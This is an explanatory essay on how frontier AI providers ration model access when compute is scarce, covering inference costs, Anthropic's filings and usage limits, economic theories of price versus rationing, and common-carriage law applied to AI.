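# Who gets access to frontier AI models when compute is scarce

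## What is scarce, and what counts as rationing

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given time. A few companies run them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These providers sell access through chat applications and through programming interfaces that let other firms build the models into their own products. During 2026, providers turned away some users and limited how much others could use because they lacked the chips to serve them. They also kept some models from the public because they judged them too dangerous to sell openly. In both cases, someone has to decide who may use a model and how much. The decision could depend on what people will pay, how far the provider can trust them, what the public gains from their work, or whether they study the safety of the models. How well each criterion works depends partly on what is scarce and why.

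### What one more user costs

The scarce resource is compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run AI models. Training runs huge amounts of data through a model to adjust its weights, the very large collection of numbers that determines how it behaves. A developer pays for training roughly once per model, and the cost does not depend on how many people use the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires a new calculation using the weights, so longer answers take more compute. An AI agent that works on a programming job for hours can use millions of tokens.

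Unlike a frontier AI model, ordinary software doesn't cost its maker money each time someone uses it. When a company sells one more copy of a spreadsheet program, the buyer's computer does the work, so the seller's costs barely rise.

The marginal cost of serving one more user also changes with the hour. Chips process many requests together. If the machines are half empty, an extra request costs little more than the electricity. If they are full, it displaces someone else's request, and its cost is the value of that request.

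Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion. That is about 15 cents for each dollar of sales, much like a software company, but it leaves out the value of what the chips could have been doing instead. Anthropic used far more compute for research than for customers, though sources disagree on how much more. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, while Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives $8.9 billion for all computing in the half-year, with less than a third of it going to customers. Downing's lower total is more plausible because Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the second quarter's compute bill at $5.6 billion.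 On Kahn's numbers, the first quarter would therefore have cost more than the second, even though revenue more than doubled between the two. On either account, a customer who wants more of Claude is competing for compute with Anthropic's own researchers as well as with other customers.

### Would more chips end it?

Rationing means allocating a scarce good by some rule other than letting the price rise until demand equals supply. Usage limits on flat-price subscriptions, waiting lists, and caps on what one customer may buy are all rationing. An auction is not rationing in this sense, even though it may leave poorer bidders with nothing.

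Providers ration for two reasons, which can usually be told apart by asking whether more chips would end the shortage. If a provider with twice as many chips would serve everyone who asks at the going price, the problem is capacity scarcity. If the provider, or a government with authority over it, would still withhold the model, the scarcity is imposed.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in April 2026 is the obvious example of imposed scarcity. Anton Leicht's essay *Cut Off* (May 2026) describes how Anthropic announced a model with a considerable ability to find and patch software flaws, and offered it only to a short list of American companies. More chips would not have given the public access. OpenAI then did much the same with its own cybersecurity model.

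A shortage of chips might have kept the Mythos release small even if nobody had worried about hackers. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that a draft blog post, which Anthropic made public by accident, described Mythos as "a large, compute-intensive model" and "very expensive". Outsiders cannot add chips to see whether the release would grow, and a provider has some incentive to stress the security reason, since caution sounds better than having bought too little hardware.

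A provider can be short of chips while plenty exist elsewhere, some of them idle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* roughly estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measure), of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the world total. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a September survey of organisations with at least 100 employees and of consultants to them, 81% of the enterprises running AI in production said the chips they used were idle at least half the time. An idle chip in a bank's server room doesn't help Claude customers unless Anthropic can rent it. So the useful question is whether a provider's shortage would end if that provider had more chips.

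A provider could also ease the shortage for customers by moving chips from research to serving them. The shortage is therefore partly a choice, but a company that stops training will soon have no frontier model to sell.

### The shortage in 2026

The clearest case of capacity scarcity involves Google and Meta. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not provide as much computing capacity as Meta wanted. According to Constantin's summary, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026), several Google clients faced restrictions, Meta more than most, and Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. Meta had been using Gemini to automate the removal of harmful content and scams because Gemini did this better than Meta's own Llama models, and it has been shifting work to a newer in-house model, Muse Spark. Both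 companies declined to comment, so the story rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, Google capped a wealthy customer's usage when it could have raised the price until Meta wanted less. Google and Meta are also rivals in AI, so a cap caused by a chip shortage can hurt a competitor whether or not anyone intended it.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's server capacity was not keeping pace with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Axios notes that providers have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. Unused chips reduce their margins, but customers leave if they buy too little.

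The best evidence that compute was scarce is the premium Anthropic paid for more of it. In October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, and amended it a week later. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, report from the amended version that in the third quarter Anthropic took on short-term capacity worth $5.0 billion, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Anthropic says it buys short-term compute during periods of high demand. Partly as a result, its compute costs rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in that quarter, from 48 cents in the quarter before.

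Anthropic is short of compute despite rapidly increasing its spending on it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that growth at about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Money does not fully solve the problem, because the large cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic also build their own AI products. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Other firms met physical limits too. In April, the research firm Futurum Group (2026) surveyed people who make decisions about data centres, and 26% named chip supply as the biggest constraint on expanding their computing, while 23% named power or cooling. The survey concerns firms building capacity, so it is weak evidence about the experience of chatbot subscribers.

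The shortage may not last. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or is subject to termination rights. Nearly all of that uncertain portion falls due after September 2027. Anthropic's customers have promised much less, and Kahn points out that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If demand stalls while the new data centres arrive, Anthropic could be left with idle chips.

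### Leicht's case that scarcity will last

Leicht, by contrast, expects access to the frontier to become scarcer and more selective, and thinks people who count on abundant AI are making a mistake. The argument has several premises, some stronger than others.

Leicht calls access to a frontier model a zero-sum game because serving each additional customer takes up chips. Leicht infers that a foreign government or firm cannot rely on its value as a customer to secure access, as a software buyer can. The argument holds in any hour when the machines are full, but it holds less well over a year, because revenue from new customers pays for more chips, as Anthropic's spending shows.

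Leicht then predicts that demand for compute will grow faster than new capacity is built. If AI systems come to rival human workers, reproducing that much human activity would take a "staggering" number of tokens. The prediction depends on how useful AI becomes as well as on chips, so a reader who doubts that AI will do most office work can reasonably doubt the shortage too.

Leicht's next premise is that efficiency gains will not make the successor to Mythos cheap, even though Mythos-level ability may be very cheap within a year. Leicht writes that "frontier capabilities have grown more expensive month-to-month for years now." Cheap copies of last year's model will not satisfy people, because firms need to keep up with their rivals and defenders with attackers.

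Developers also restrict access for security reasons, holding back models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They worry about distillation too, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Leicht credits distillation with part of the success of companies six to nine months behind the frontier. A developer with only those months to recover its research costs will want to know much more about who is buying. Leicht also expects the US government to gain a say over releases and eventually use it as leverage in trade and diplomacy.

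In Leicht's picture, a new model goes first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that have passed strict checks. A few months after development, everyone gets some access, often through a restricted product and with too few tokens to use the model well. Unlimited access comes only when the next model is already going through the same stages.

Two of Leicht's remedies address different kinds of scarcity. Building many more data centres would ease capacity scarcity. Hardening the world against misuse, for instance by screening the manufacture of biological material, would ease imposed scarcity, because developers have less reason to withhold a model that can do less harm. Each remedy does little about the other kind.

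### Falling costs and rising frontiers

The obvious objection is that AI is getting cheaper very fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the price of a given level of performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. A second study it cites found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another. This section uses 10-fold, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, as a working figure.

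These estimates don't refute Leicht, because they hold capability fixed, while Leicht is talking about the best capability available, which keeps improving. Suppose a task costs $10 on this year's best model. If prices fall 10-fold, an equally good model will do it for $1 a year from now. But suppose there is a better model by then, and it costs 15 times as much to run as the $1 model. The task would then cost $15 on the best model, 50% more than this year, even though the price of this year's capability had fallen 10-fold.

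More generally, suppose a new frontier model costs *k* times as much to run as a model of last year's standard costs by then. If prices for that standard have fallen 10-fold, the price of being at the frontier changes by a factor of *k*/10, so it rises only if *k* is above 10. If prices fall faster, *k* has to be larger for the frontier to get more expensive. The 15 above is invented, and Leicht gives no figures for the claim that the frontier has been getting more expensive. Anthropic describes Mythos as very expensive, which fits the claim, but it is one model.

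Scarcity can persist even where *k* is small, because people use more of what gets cheaper. Anthropic's total cost of serving tokens rose to 2.35 times what it had been a year earlier. If its unit costs fell 10-fold over that year, the money would have bought more than 20 times as much work of a fixed quality as the year before. Customers took the savings as more use, better models, or both, and the company still ran short of compute.

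Leicht's argument depends mostly on the premise that users need the best model. For some users this is true. A bank whose attackers have this month's model isn't helped much by getting it next year. Other users have a job with a fixed standard, such as turning a doctor's dictation into a tidy letter, and once a cheap model meets that standard they no longer need to wait for a better one. That may not take long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Because anyone can download an open model's weights, this lag also roughly limits how long a provider can keep an ability scarce by withholding it, possibly to months. Leicht looks right about the newest models and the people who compete by using them, but too pessimistic about everybody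 else.

### Three buyers and 1,000 units

A small example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a provider can supply 1,000 units of inference an hour from its best model, and has no security reason to refuse anyone. These are the people who want it:

| Buyer | Units wanted per hour | Most the buyer would pay per unit |
|---|---|---|
| A trading firm | 900 | $8 |
| A hospital | 300 | $3 |
| 200 students, one unit each | 200 | $1 |

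The firm and the hospital can each use a partial allocation. Together the buyers want 1,400 units, 400 more than the provider has. This is capacity scarcity, because with another 400 units the provider could serve them all at a price of $1.

The last column shows what each buyer would spend, which can be a poor guide to what the work is worth to others. The hospital may offer $3 because its budget is tight, even though its patients have a great deal at stake. A student may offer $1 because they can't afford more. Until more chips arrive, 400 of the 1,400 units requested go unserved every hour, whichever rule the provider adopts.

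## Allocation by price, tier and queue

The provider in the example could raise its price until buyers want no more than 1,000 units an hour. At $1 they want 1,400. Just above $1 the students drop out, and demand falls to 1,200. The market clears at $3, where the hospital neither gains nor loses by buying. The trading firm gets 900 units, the hospital takes the remaining 100, the students get none, and the provider collects $3,000.

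No other division of the 1,000 units is worth more, measured by what the buyers would pay. The units are worth $7,500 to the buyers who get them (900 at $8 and 100 at $3), while cutting every order by the same proportion would lower the total to about $5,930. But these totals count the hospital's work at only $3 a unit. If a unit does more than $8 worth of good for patients, moving 200 units from the firm to the hospital would be an improvement, and allocation by price won't move them.

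### The argument for price

Defenders of allocation by price argue that what people will pay is a good guide to how much they value something, that high prices pay for new capacity, and that no official has to judge who deserves what.

The claim about officials is the strongest. An official dividing up the 1,000 units would have to ask the firm and the hospital what the units are worth, and both would have reason to exaggerate. A price makes exaggeration expensive. But the provider won't necessarily set the price at $3. If it charges everyone $8, it earns $7,200 an hour by selling 900 units and leaves 100 idle. Rivals limit how far a provider can raise its price, though there are few of them at the frontier. A provider that can charge each customer a different price can sell all 1,000 units for up to $7,500 an hour, which is one reason to expect tiers.

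The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, complains that alternatives to pricing treat goods "like manna from heaven", even though the method of allocation affects how much people produce. Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) accepts this for competitive industries, where a surge in demand soon brings more supply. In a concentrated industry, the essay argues, the surge mostly raises prices, and inequality does more harm.

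Frontier AI looks like the competitive case over several years and the concentrated one over several months, because revenue buys chips slowly. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* (May 2026) lists an agreement with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts of capacity, which will only begin to come online in 2027. Anthropic got chips faster by renting all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which helped Claude users but mostly changed who was using the chips. A provider with high revenue may also choose not to buy more compute. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term.

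Econlib's *Who gains under non-price rationing?* notes that wealthier people got many of the first Covid vaccine doses even where governments refused to ration by price. Similarly, AI subscribers on more expensive plans get priority when a provider is short of capacity. Anyone who objects to rationing by price because it favours the rich therefore also has to show that the alternative favours them less.

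### When equal shares reach need better

That leaves the claim that willingness to pay tracks value. The economist Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, worked out when it does. Weitzman imagines a fixed stock of some good that society wants to reach the people who need it most. A person's need is how much they would buy compared with other people on the same income. Each person's demand at price *p* is

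*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

where *A* and *B* are constants, *ε* is the person's need (zero on average) and *λ* is how much an extra dollar matters to them (one on average, and higher for the poor). Ideally, everyone would get the average share plus their own *ε*, which is what they would buy if all incomes were equal.

Weitzman compares two crude rules: selling at the market-clearing price and giving everyone the same share. He measures each rule's error as the average squared gap between what people get and what they ideally would get. Equal shares don't vary with need, so their error is the variance of *ε*. Allocation by price responds fully to need but also to income, so its error is *B*²*p*² times the variance of *λ*. Price therefore does better when needs differ a lot and incomes differ little.

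Suppose the average share is 10 units, *ε* has a standard deviation of 3, and *λ* has a standard deviation of 0.2. The error from equal shares is 9. If *Bp* is 10, the error from price is 100 × 0.04 = 4, so price allocates better. If demand then surges while the stock stays the same, and the clearing price doubles, *Bp* rises to 20. The error from price becomes 400 × 0.04 = 16, so equal shares allocate better. Weitzman notes that a shortage that pushes up the clearing price strengthens the case for rationing.

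Needs for AI vary enormously, which favors allocation by price. A programmer running several agents may want thousands of times as many tokens as someone drafting a letter, so equal shares would leave the programmer short and the letter writer with tokens to spare. But the clearing price in a severe shortage could be high, which favors rationing. Weighing the two effects with Weitzman's formula would require data that nobody seems to have. The formula also assumes that consumers are people, and it's unclear what *λ* would mean for a trading firm. Weitzman also sets aside what happens to the money, while warning that this "might just be the most relevant consideration of all."

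Weitzman agrees that letting people sell their rations makes both buyers and sellers better off in their own judgment, but the good may still end up with the rich rather than with those who need it most.

### Which goods to take out of the market

In *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, the economist James Tobin (1970) defended equal, non-market distribution for a limited class of goods, the essentials of life. His general remedy for poverty was cash transfers that would shrink as a household's income rose, leaving markets to set relative prices (Dimand 2003). Weitzman adds that, for Tobin, the choice between prices and quotas depended heavily on whether supply could respond.

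Frontier AI meets Tobin's supply condition in the short run, because chips take time to arrive. It is less clearly an essential good. Some kind of AI help may already be an essential, like basic schooling or legal aid, but a student who needs an essay explained can usually manage with a model well behind the frontier. Tobin's argument therefore supports a guaranteed minimum much better than it supports equal shares of the best model.

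*Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2024) gives a more exact account of when below-market prices make sense. In its model, an authority that cares about inequality has a fixed supply of goods of varying quality. It can see a label for each person, such as "income below a certain level", and can learn what people will pay by offering them choices, but it can't see how badly off they are. Each person has a welfare weight, which is the social value of giving that person one more dollar. The authority's revenue also has a weight, which is the social value of spending a dollar on the best available cause.

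Selling below the market price makes sense in two situations. The first is when the authority can use a label to identify a group whose average welfare weight is higher than the weight on revenue, and everyone in the group wants the good. This can only happen if the authority cannot send the group cash, perhaps for political reasons. Food stamps are the standard example. The second is when a low bid is strong evidence of hardship, as it may be for an important medical treatment. The authority can then offer a cheaper, lower-quality version, such as care with a longer wait, and richer people will pay more to avoid it.

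Even so, it is often best to allocate most goods through the market. In one example, Akbarpour and colleagues assume that willingness to pay is spread evenly across a group and that a dollar of revenue is worth as much as a dollar held by the average member. However unequal the group is, the best rule leaves at least about 80% of the goods in the market. For companies, they generally recommend the market price, because a dollar probably does more good in the public budget than in a firm's account.

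On this reasoning, the trading firm should pay the full price. The students have a better claim to a discount because a provider can check enrolment. However, a low bid from a student may only show a lack of interest, and a cheaper, weaker model would suit many of them. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (Kang and Watt, 2024) studies a setting closer to this one, in which people can leave the public programme and buy privately. The best design there combines a public option, subsidies and a market that the government leaves alone. Private alternatives limit how much the government can redistribute, but they strengthen the case for a non-market option.

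Helping the hospital is harder because supply is fixed, so a subsidy raises the price. Suppose a government subsidises the hospital enough for it to outbid the firm. The hospital gets its 300 units, which is 200 more than before, and the firm gets 700. The clearing price rises from $3 to $8. The provider's income rises from $3,000 an hour to $8,000, of which the taxpayer pays $1,500 if the hospital still spends only $900 itself.

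### How providers charge

Real providers combine prices with several kinds of cap, although the theory suggests that a profit-seeking provider should stick to market prices because it weights revenue heavily. Anthropic is a good example, since it uses nearly all of these kinds of cap.

Developers who build Claude into their own software pay by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, its most expensive current model on general sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much. Customers who can wait may submit jobs in batches at a 50% discount, and those in a hurry can pay double for a fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly. A million output tokens from Fable therefore cost $20, $40 or $80, depending on how soon the customer wants them. The gap was wider in an older list, Anthropic's *Claude Model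 Pricing*, which shows one model at $12.50 in batch and $150 in fast mode.

Batch customers are in effect waiting in a queue. *Queues, Rations, and Market* (Sah, 1987) extended Weitzman's comparison to queues, in which people normally spend time instead of money. Here, the provider gives customers a discount for waiting, so it can run their jobs when its chips would otherwise be idle. This benefits customers who can wait, and also those who need answers at busy times, because fewer requests compete with theirs. The discount itself doesn't help chatbot users who need an immediate reply.

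These prices don't change with the hour of the day, and list prices have fallen during the shortage. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $40 for its successor. The newer model may need less compute per token, but either way, Anthropic doesn't rely on price to keep demand within capacity.

It also sets rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time. Its developer customers fall into Start, Build and Scale tiers, with higher limits in each successive tier, and anyone who wants more has to talk to the sales team. Rate limits stop a large customer from using up the capacity that small customers need. But they also mean that a new firm with a sudden need may have to wait, even if it is ready to pay the list price for more tokens. Large buyers may also negotiate volume discounts, so the heaviest users can pay less per token than others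 in a shortage.

Other buyers reserve capacity to guarantee access. They commit to spending in advance, and the provider sets aside enough compute to serve them. Anthropic offers a priority tier for customers who care most about availability and predictable pricing. If the trading firm in the example reserved 900 units and used 600 in a quiet hour, 300 would sit idle unless the provider could lend them to the hospital and take them back at short notice. Reserved capacity suits big firms with steady needs, but it makes supply less certain for everyone else. Reserving a share for a class of users, such as hospitals, raises different questions, because the members of that class may not have paid for it.

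Ordinary users mostly meet a flat monthly fee. Once they have paid it, another question costs them nothing, so flat fees nearly always come with limits. In late 2026 Anthropic offered individuals these plans:

| Plan | Price per month | Weekly limit | Five-hour limit | Use of Fable | Priority at busy times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | No |
| Pro | $17–20 | 1x | 1x | Only with extra credits | No |
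| Max | $100 | 5x | 5x | Up to half the weekly limit | Yes |
| Ultra | $200 | 10x | None for verified accounts | Up to half the weekly limit | Yes |

With Pro at $20, all three paid plans cost the same per unit of weekly allowance. The more expensive plans add access to Fable within the allowance, a looser five-hour limit, a better place in the queue and some credit for developers. Within any plan, light users subsidise heavy ones. But for business customers, GMT8 Press reports that Anthropic replaced a fee of up to $200 per user with a $20 base fee plus usage charges. Anthropic explained that some users kept hitting their limits while others paid for an allowance they never used. Light users gain from the change, while one analyst estimated that it could triple the bill for heavy users.

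### Peak hours, March to May 2026

On 26 March 2026, Anthropic announced that subscribers and free users would use up their five-hour allowance faster at peak times. The AI Economy's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) reports that the weekly limits stayed the same. A member of Anthropic's technical staff estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, especially on the Pro plan, and advised people to move heavy background jobs to quieter hours. Days earlier, the company had tried an incentive, temporarily offering double usage outside 5am to 11am Pacific time on weekdays.

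This works like an electricity tariff that charges more in the evening, except that peak use takes more of a customer's allowance. It shifts demand between hours without raising anyone's fee. People who had to work at set times lost most, those who could run their jobs overnight lost little, and light users probably gained from shorter delays. If the peak was the same as in the earlier offer, it covered the working morning in New York and the afternoon in western Europe, but not most of the working day in California or any of it in Beijing. Anthropic's rule thus favoured some users over others because of their time zone, regardless of need or willingness to pay.

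Rivals were quick to respond. When Anthropic cut its limits, OpenAI said it would double its own, according to Axios.

In May, Anthropic stopped reducing peak-hour limits in Claude Code, its programming tool, for Pro and Max accounts. It also doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on the paid plans and raised the limits for developers using its Opus models. The company credited several recent deals, including the SpaceX deal, which would supply more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. The timing is consistent with scarce capacity, since the peak-hour reduction ended when more chips had arrived or were about to. SlashGear's *What Is The 5-Hour Limit On Claude's Free Plan* notes that only paying subscribers got higher limits, so free users, who had also faced the reduction in March, did not benefit.

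### Why a hidden limit is hard to judge

Developers can estimate what a job will cost. At list prices, an Opus 5.5 session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 50 cents. Subscribers can't make the same estimate, because Anthropic states their limits as multiples of an amount it doesn't publish. The multiples can also be misleading. The $200 plan was called "Max 20x" until October 2026, but 梦瑶 (2026) points out in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* that the 20 referred to the five-hour window and that the weekly allowance was 10 times Pro's.

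Providers can also change a limit without changing the fee. In a 2025 help page, *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, Anthropic reserved the right to limit usage in other ways "at our discretion" to manage capacity and keep access fair. 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) reports that OpenAI doubled the allowance on several of its more expensive plans in October, a day before Anthropic removed the five-hour cap on Ultra, so subscribers got more for the same money. Cutting a limit without lowering the fee is in effect a price rise, though the bill stays the same.

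The quality of answers can change as well. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort that Claude Code puts into a task, which uses fewer tokens. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it was responding to complaints that Claude used too many tokens, and that it had told users through a pop-up. Many said they hadn't noticed. Some suspected the real reason was a shortage of chips, which Anthropic denied.

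On 26 March, the day of the peak-hour announcement, Anthropic also shipped a change with a bug that made Claude Code keep discarding its earlier reasoning, which drained subscribers' allowances too fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company explained this only on 23 April, when it reset every subscriber's limits. For four weeks, a programmer who ran out of allowance by mid-morning couldn't tell whether the cause was the new policy, a fault or their own habits. Some users called that spring's changes stealth price hikes. These faults did not affect customers who paid by the token through the developer interface.

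Per-token prices also don't show the cost of a finished job, which is what customers care about. A model that gives needlessly long answers or fails on the first attempt can cost more than one with a higher token price. But customers see the bill and can test two models on the same job. Many people reasonably prefer a flat fee because it gives them a known monthly cost and lets them experiment without counting tokens. Anthropic could keep the flat fee and still publish each allowance in tokens, with a dated notice whenever it changes.

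## Common carriage: a duty to serve without discrimination

Anthropic can set and change its prices and limits at its discretion, and it can refuse a customer. Common carriage restricts that freedom in some other industries by requiring certain businesses to serve all comers on reasonable terms without unjust discrimination.

The duty applies to a business that holds itself out to the public, meaning that it offers its service to anyone who pays instead of choosing customers one contract at a time. A bus company does this, but a firm that drives one football club to its matches does not. A common carrier must meet any reasonable request as far as its capacity allows. Its rates must be reasonable, since otherwise it could refuse a customer by setting a price the customer couldn't pay. It also may not discriminate unjustly, which means treating customers differently when nothing about the service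 explains the difference. A railway may charge less per ton for a full carload than for a few crates because the full car costs less per ton to handle, but it may not give a shipper a lower rate just because it likes them.

By this test, Anthropic holds itself out when it sells Opus or Fable to developers at published prices. It did not do so with Mythos in April 2026, because it picked the customers itself. A duty that applies only to companies that hold themselves out this way would therefore do more to address capacity scarcity than imposed scarcity.

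English courts have applied a similar duty to innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, as Ramzanali and Rajan note in *AI Neutrality* (2026). A traveller who arrived at dusk had little choice of inn, so an innkeeper with a free bed had to offer it, though a full inn could turn people away.

In 1887 the US Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act to regulate railways, which had been giving favoured shippers secret rebates. The act required railways to charge reasonable rates and barred them from giving anyone an undue preference. When the Illinois Central had too few coal cars, it divided them among the mines but did not count the cars it sent to collect fuel for its own locomotives, so the mines that sold it fuel got more than their share. Federal regulators ordered the railway to count those cars, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910.

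The Communications Act of 1934 placed telephone companies under similar rules. Section 201 requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable charges. Section 202 prohibits unjust or unreasonable discrimination and undue preference. Carriers also pay into a universal service fund, which subsidises basic service for people who could not otherwise afford it.

### Essential facilities and net neutrality

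Under the essential facilities doctrine in antitrust law, a court may order a monopolist to share something its rivals need and can't practically duplicate, such as the only railway bridge into a city, if sharing it is feasible. Common carriage protects any customer, whereas this doctrine mainly protects competitors, and only after a lawsuit. Its standing in the United States is weak. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court noted that it had never recognised the doctrine and declined to decide whether it should. A company that lost access to Claude would also have to show that GPT and Gemini were no substitute.

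Net neutrality applies part of common carriage to companies that sell internet access, stopping them from blocking or slowing some websites for commercial reasons. Whether it applies in the United States has depended on two definitions in the Communications Act. A telecommunications service transmits what the user sends "without change in the form or content", while an information service offers a capability for generating, storing, transforming or processing information. Of the two, only a telecommunications service makes its provider a common carrier.

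The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classed broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, an information service in 2018, and a telecommunications service again in 2024, as administrations changed. On 2 January 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *In re MCP No. 185* that broadband is an information service and set aside the 2024 order. Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of the statute, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so the judges decided the best reading themselves. The groups that had defended the rules chose not to seek Supreme Court review, according to Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025). No federal net neutrality rules remain, but state laws such as California's and Washington's do, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *Why FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* notes.

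The judges did not consider AI, but a language model generates and transforms information, so it fits the definition of an information service at least as well as broadband does. If so, the FCC can't make AI providers common carriers under the current Act, and requiring them to serve customers without discrimination would take a new law.

### What a full pipeline does

Oil pipelines have been common carriers under US law since 1906. Each month, shippers nominate the volume they want to send, and nominations for a popular pipeline often exceed its capacity. The pipeline company then has to prorate, which means cutting shippers' volumes under a published rule that applies to all of them. The simplest rule cuts every shipper's volume by the same proportion.

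Suppose the provider with 1,000 units an hour did this to the trading firm, the hospital and the students. Together they want 1,400 units, so each would get 1,000/1,400, or about 71%, of what it asked for. The hospital and the students would get more than they do at the market price, and the firm would get less. The provider's income would fall from $3,000 an hour to $1,000, because it can't charge more than $1 a unit without losing the students.

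Equal proration also rewards exaggeration. If the firm asks for 1,800 units instead of 900, total requests rise to 2,300 and everyone gets about 43% of their request. The firm then receives 783 units instead of 643, and the hospital and the students receive less. They will soon learn to exaggerate too. If everyone doubles their request, they all receive what they would have received with honest requests, and the provider loses a useful guide to how much capacity to build.

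Many pipelines therefore divide most of their space according to what each shipper moved in the past, and set aside a share, often around 10%, for new shippers, who could otherwise never build up a history. Suppose the firm and the hospital are regular customers whose past use matches what they want now, and the students are new. The provider sets aside 100 units for the students and divides the other 900 between the firm and the hospital, which each get 75% of their request.

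| Buyer | Units requested | Market price | Equal proration | Equal proration, firm doubles its request | Past use, with 10% for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | 900 | 900 | 643 | 783 | 675 |
| Hospital | 300 | 100 | 214 | 130 | 225 |
| 200 students | 200 | 0 | 143 | 87 | 100 |

Past use is a poor guide when needs change quickly. A start-up whose product takes off this month has no history at its new scale, and a 10% share may be far too small for all the firms in that position. A history of use is also worth money. When the Colonial pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf Coast to the US East Coast, was full, shippers sold their space at a premium. Buyers then paid a market price after all, but the premium went to established shippers instead of the carrier.

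Oil is also easier to divide than AI work. A refinery can use 71% of the oil it ordered, but an AI agent that stops 71% of the way through a programming job may leave nothing usable. An AI provider would often do better to delay some jobs than to shorten all of them.

### The Vanderbilt proposal, clause by clause

In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan proposed a neutrality rule for AI that would require providers to treat similarly situated customers, including their own affiliates, alike. They included sample statutory text. Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group, and Rajan is a law and doctoral student at Yale.

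Clause (a) would bar a provider from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably among similarly situated customers. The ban would cover prices, discounts, speed, rate limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can use. It would protect customers without ties to the provider from favouritism towards customers it owns, invests in or partners with, and those that have invested in it.

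Ramzanali and Rajan modelled this clause on section 202 of the 1934 Act and included nothing like section 201, so a provider would not have to serve everyone who asks or charge a reasonable rate. It could charge $1,000 a token, so long as its affiliates paid the same. It could still sell different levels of service, but according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, it could not discriminate among customers within a level. Anthropic could therefore keep its batch discount and fast mode.

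Clause (b) bans specific practices, and (b)(2) matters most in a shortage. It forbids a provider from prioritising its limited computing in a way that favours an affiliate. This risk is realistic, since Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigators found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve an AI developer with which it had a partnership.

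Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini, which Google also runs in its search engine, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. If it limited Meta but not its own products, it did what Ramzanali and Rajan want to prevent. Their text might not cover this, because (b)(2) concerns favouring an affiliated "person", and Gmail is a Google product rather than a separate company. Their explanation of the rule does cover a provider's "own uses", and the statute should too, as the coal-car order of 1910 did for railways.

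Another gap is that the duty may not cover training, since clause (b)(2) applies to compute "used to make available a foundation model", which sounds like inference. A provider could treat all its customers equally and still leave them short of compute by moving chips to research. Anthropic already uses more compute for research than for serving customers. Closing the gap would require letting a regulator decide how much research a company may do, a far more intrusive power.

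The other bans in clause (b) would stop a provider from:

- bundling the model with a product the customer doesn't need in order to use it;
- charging customers for switching models or using several at once;
- using a customer's confidential business information to compete with its app;
- making access conditional on any of the banned practices.

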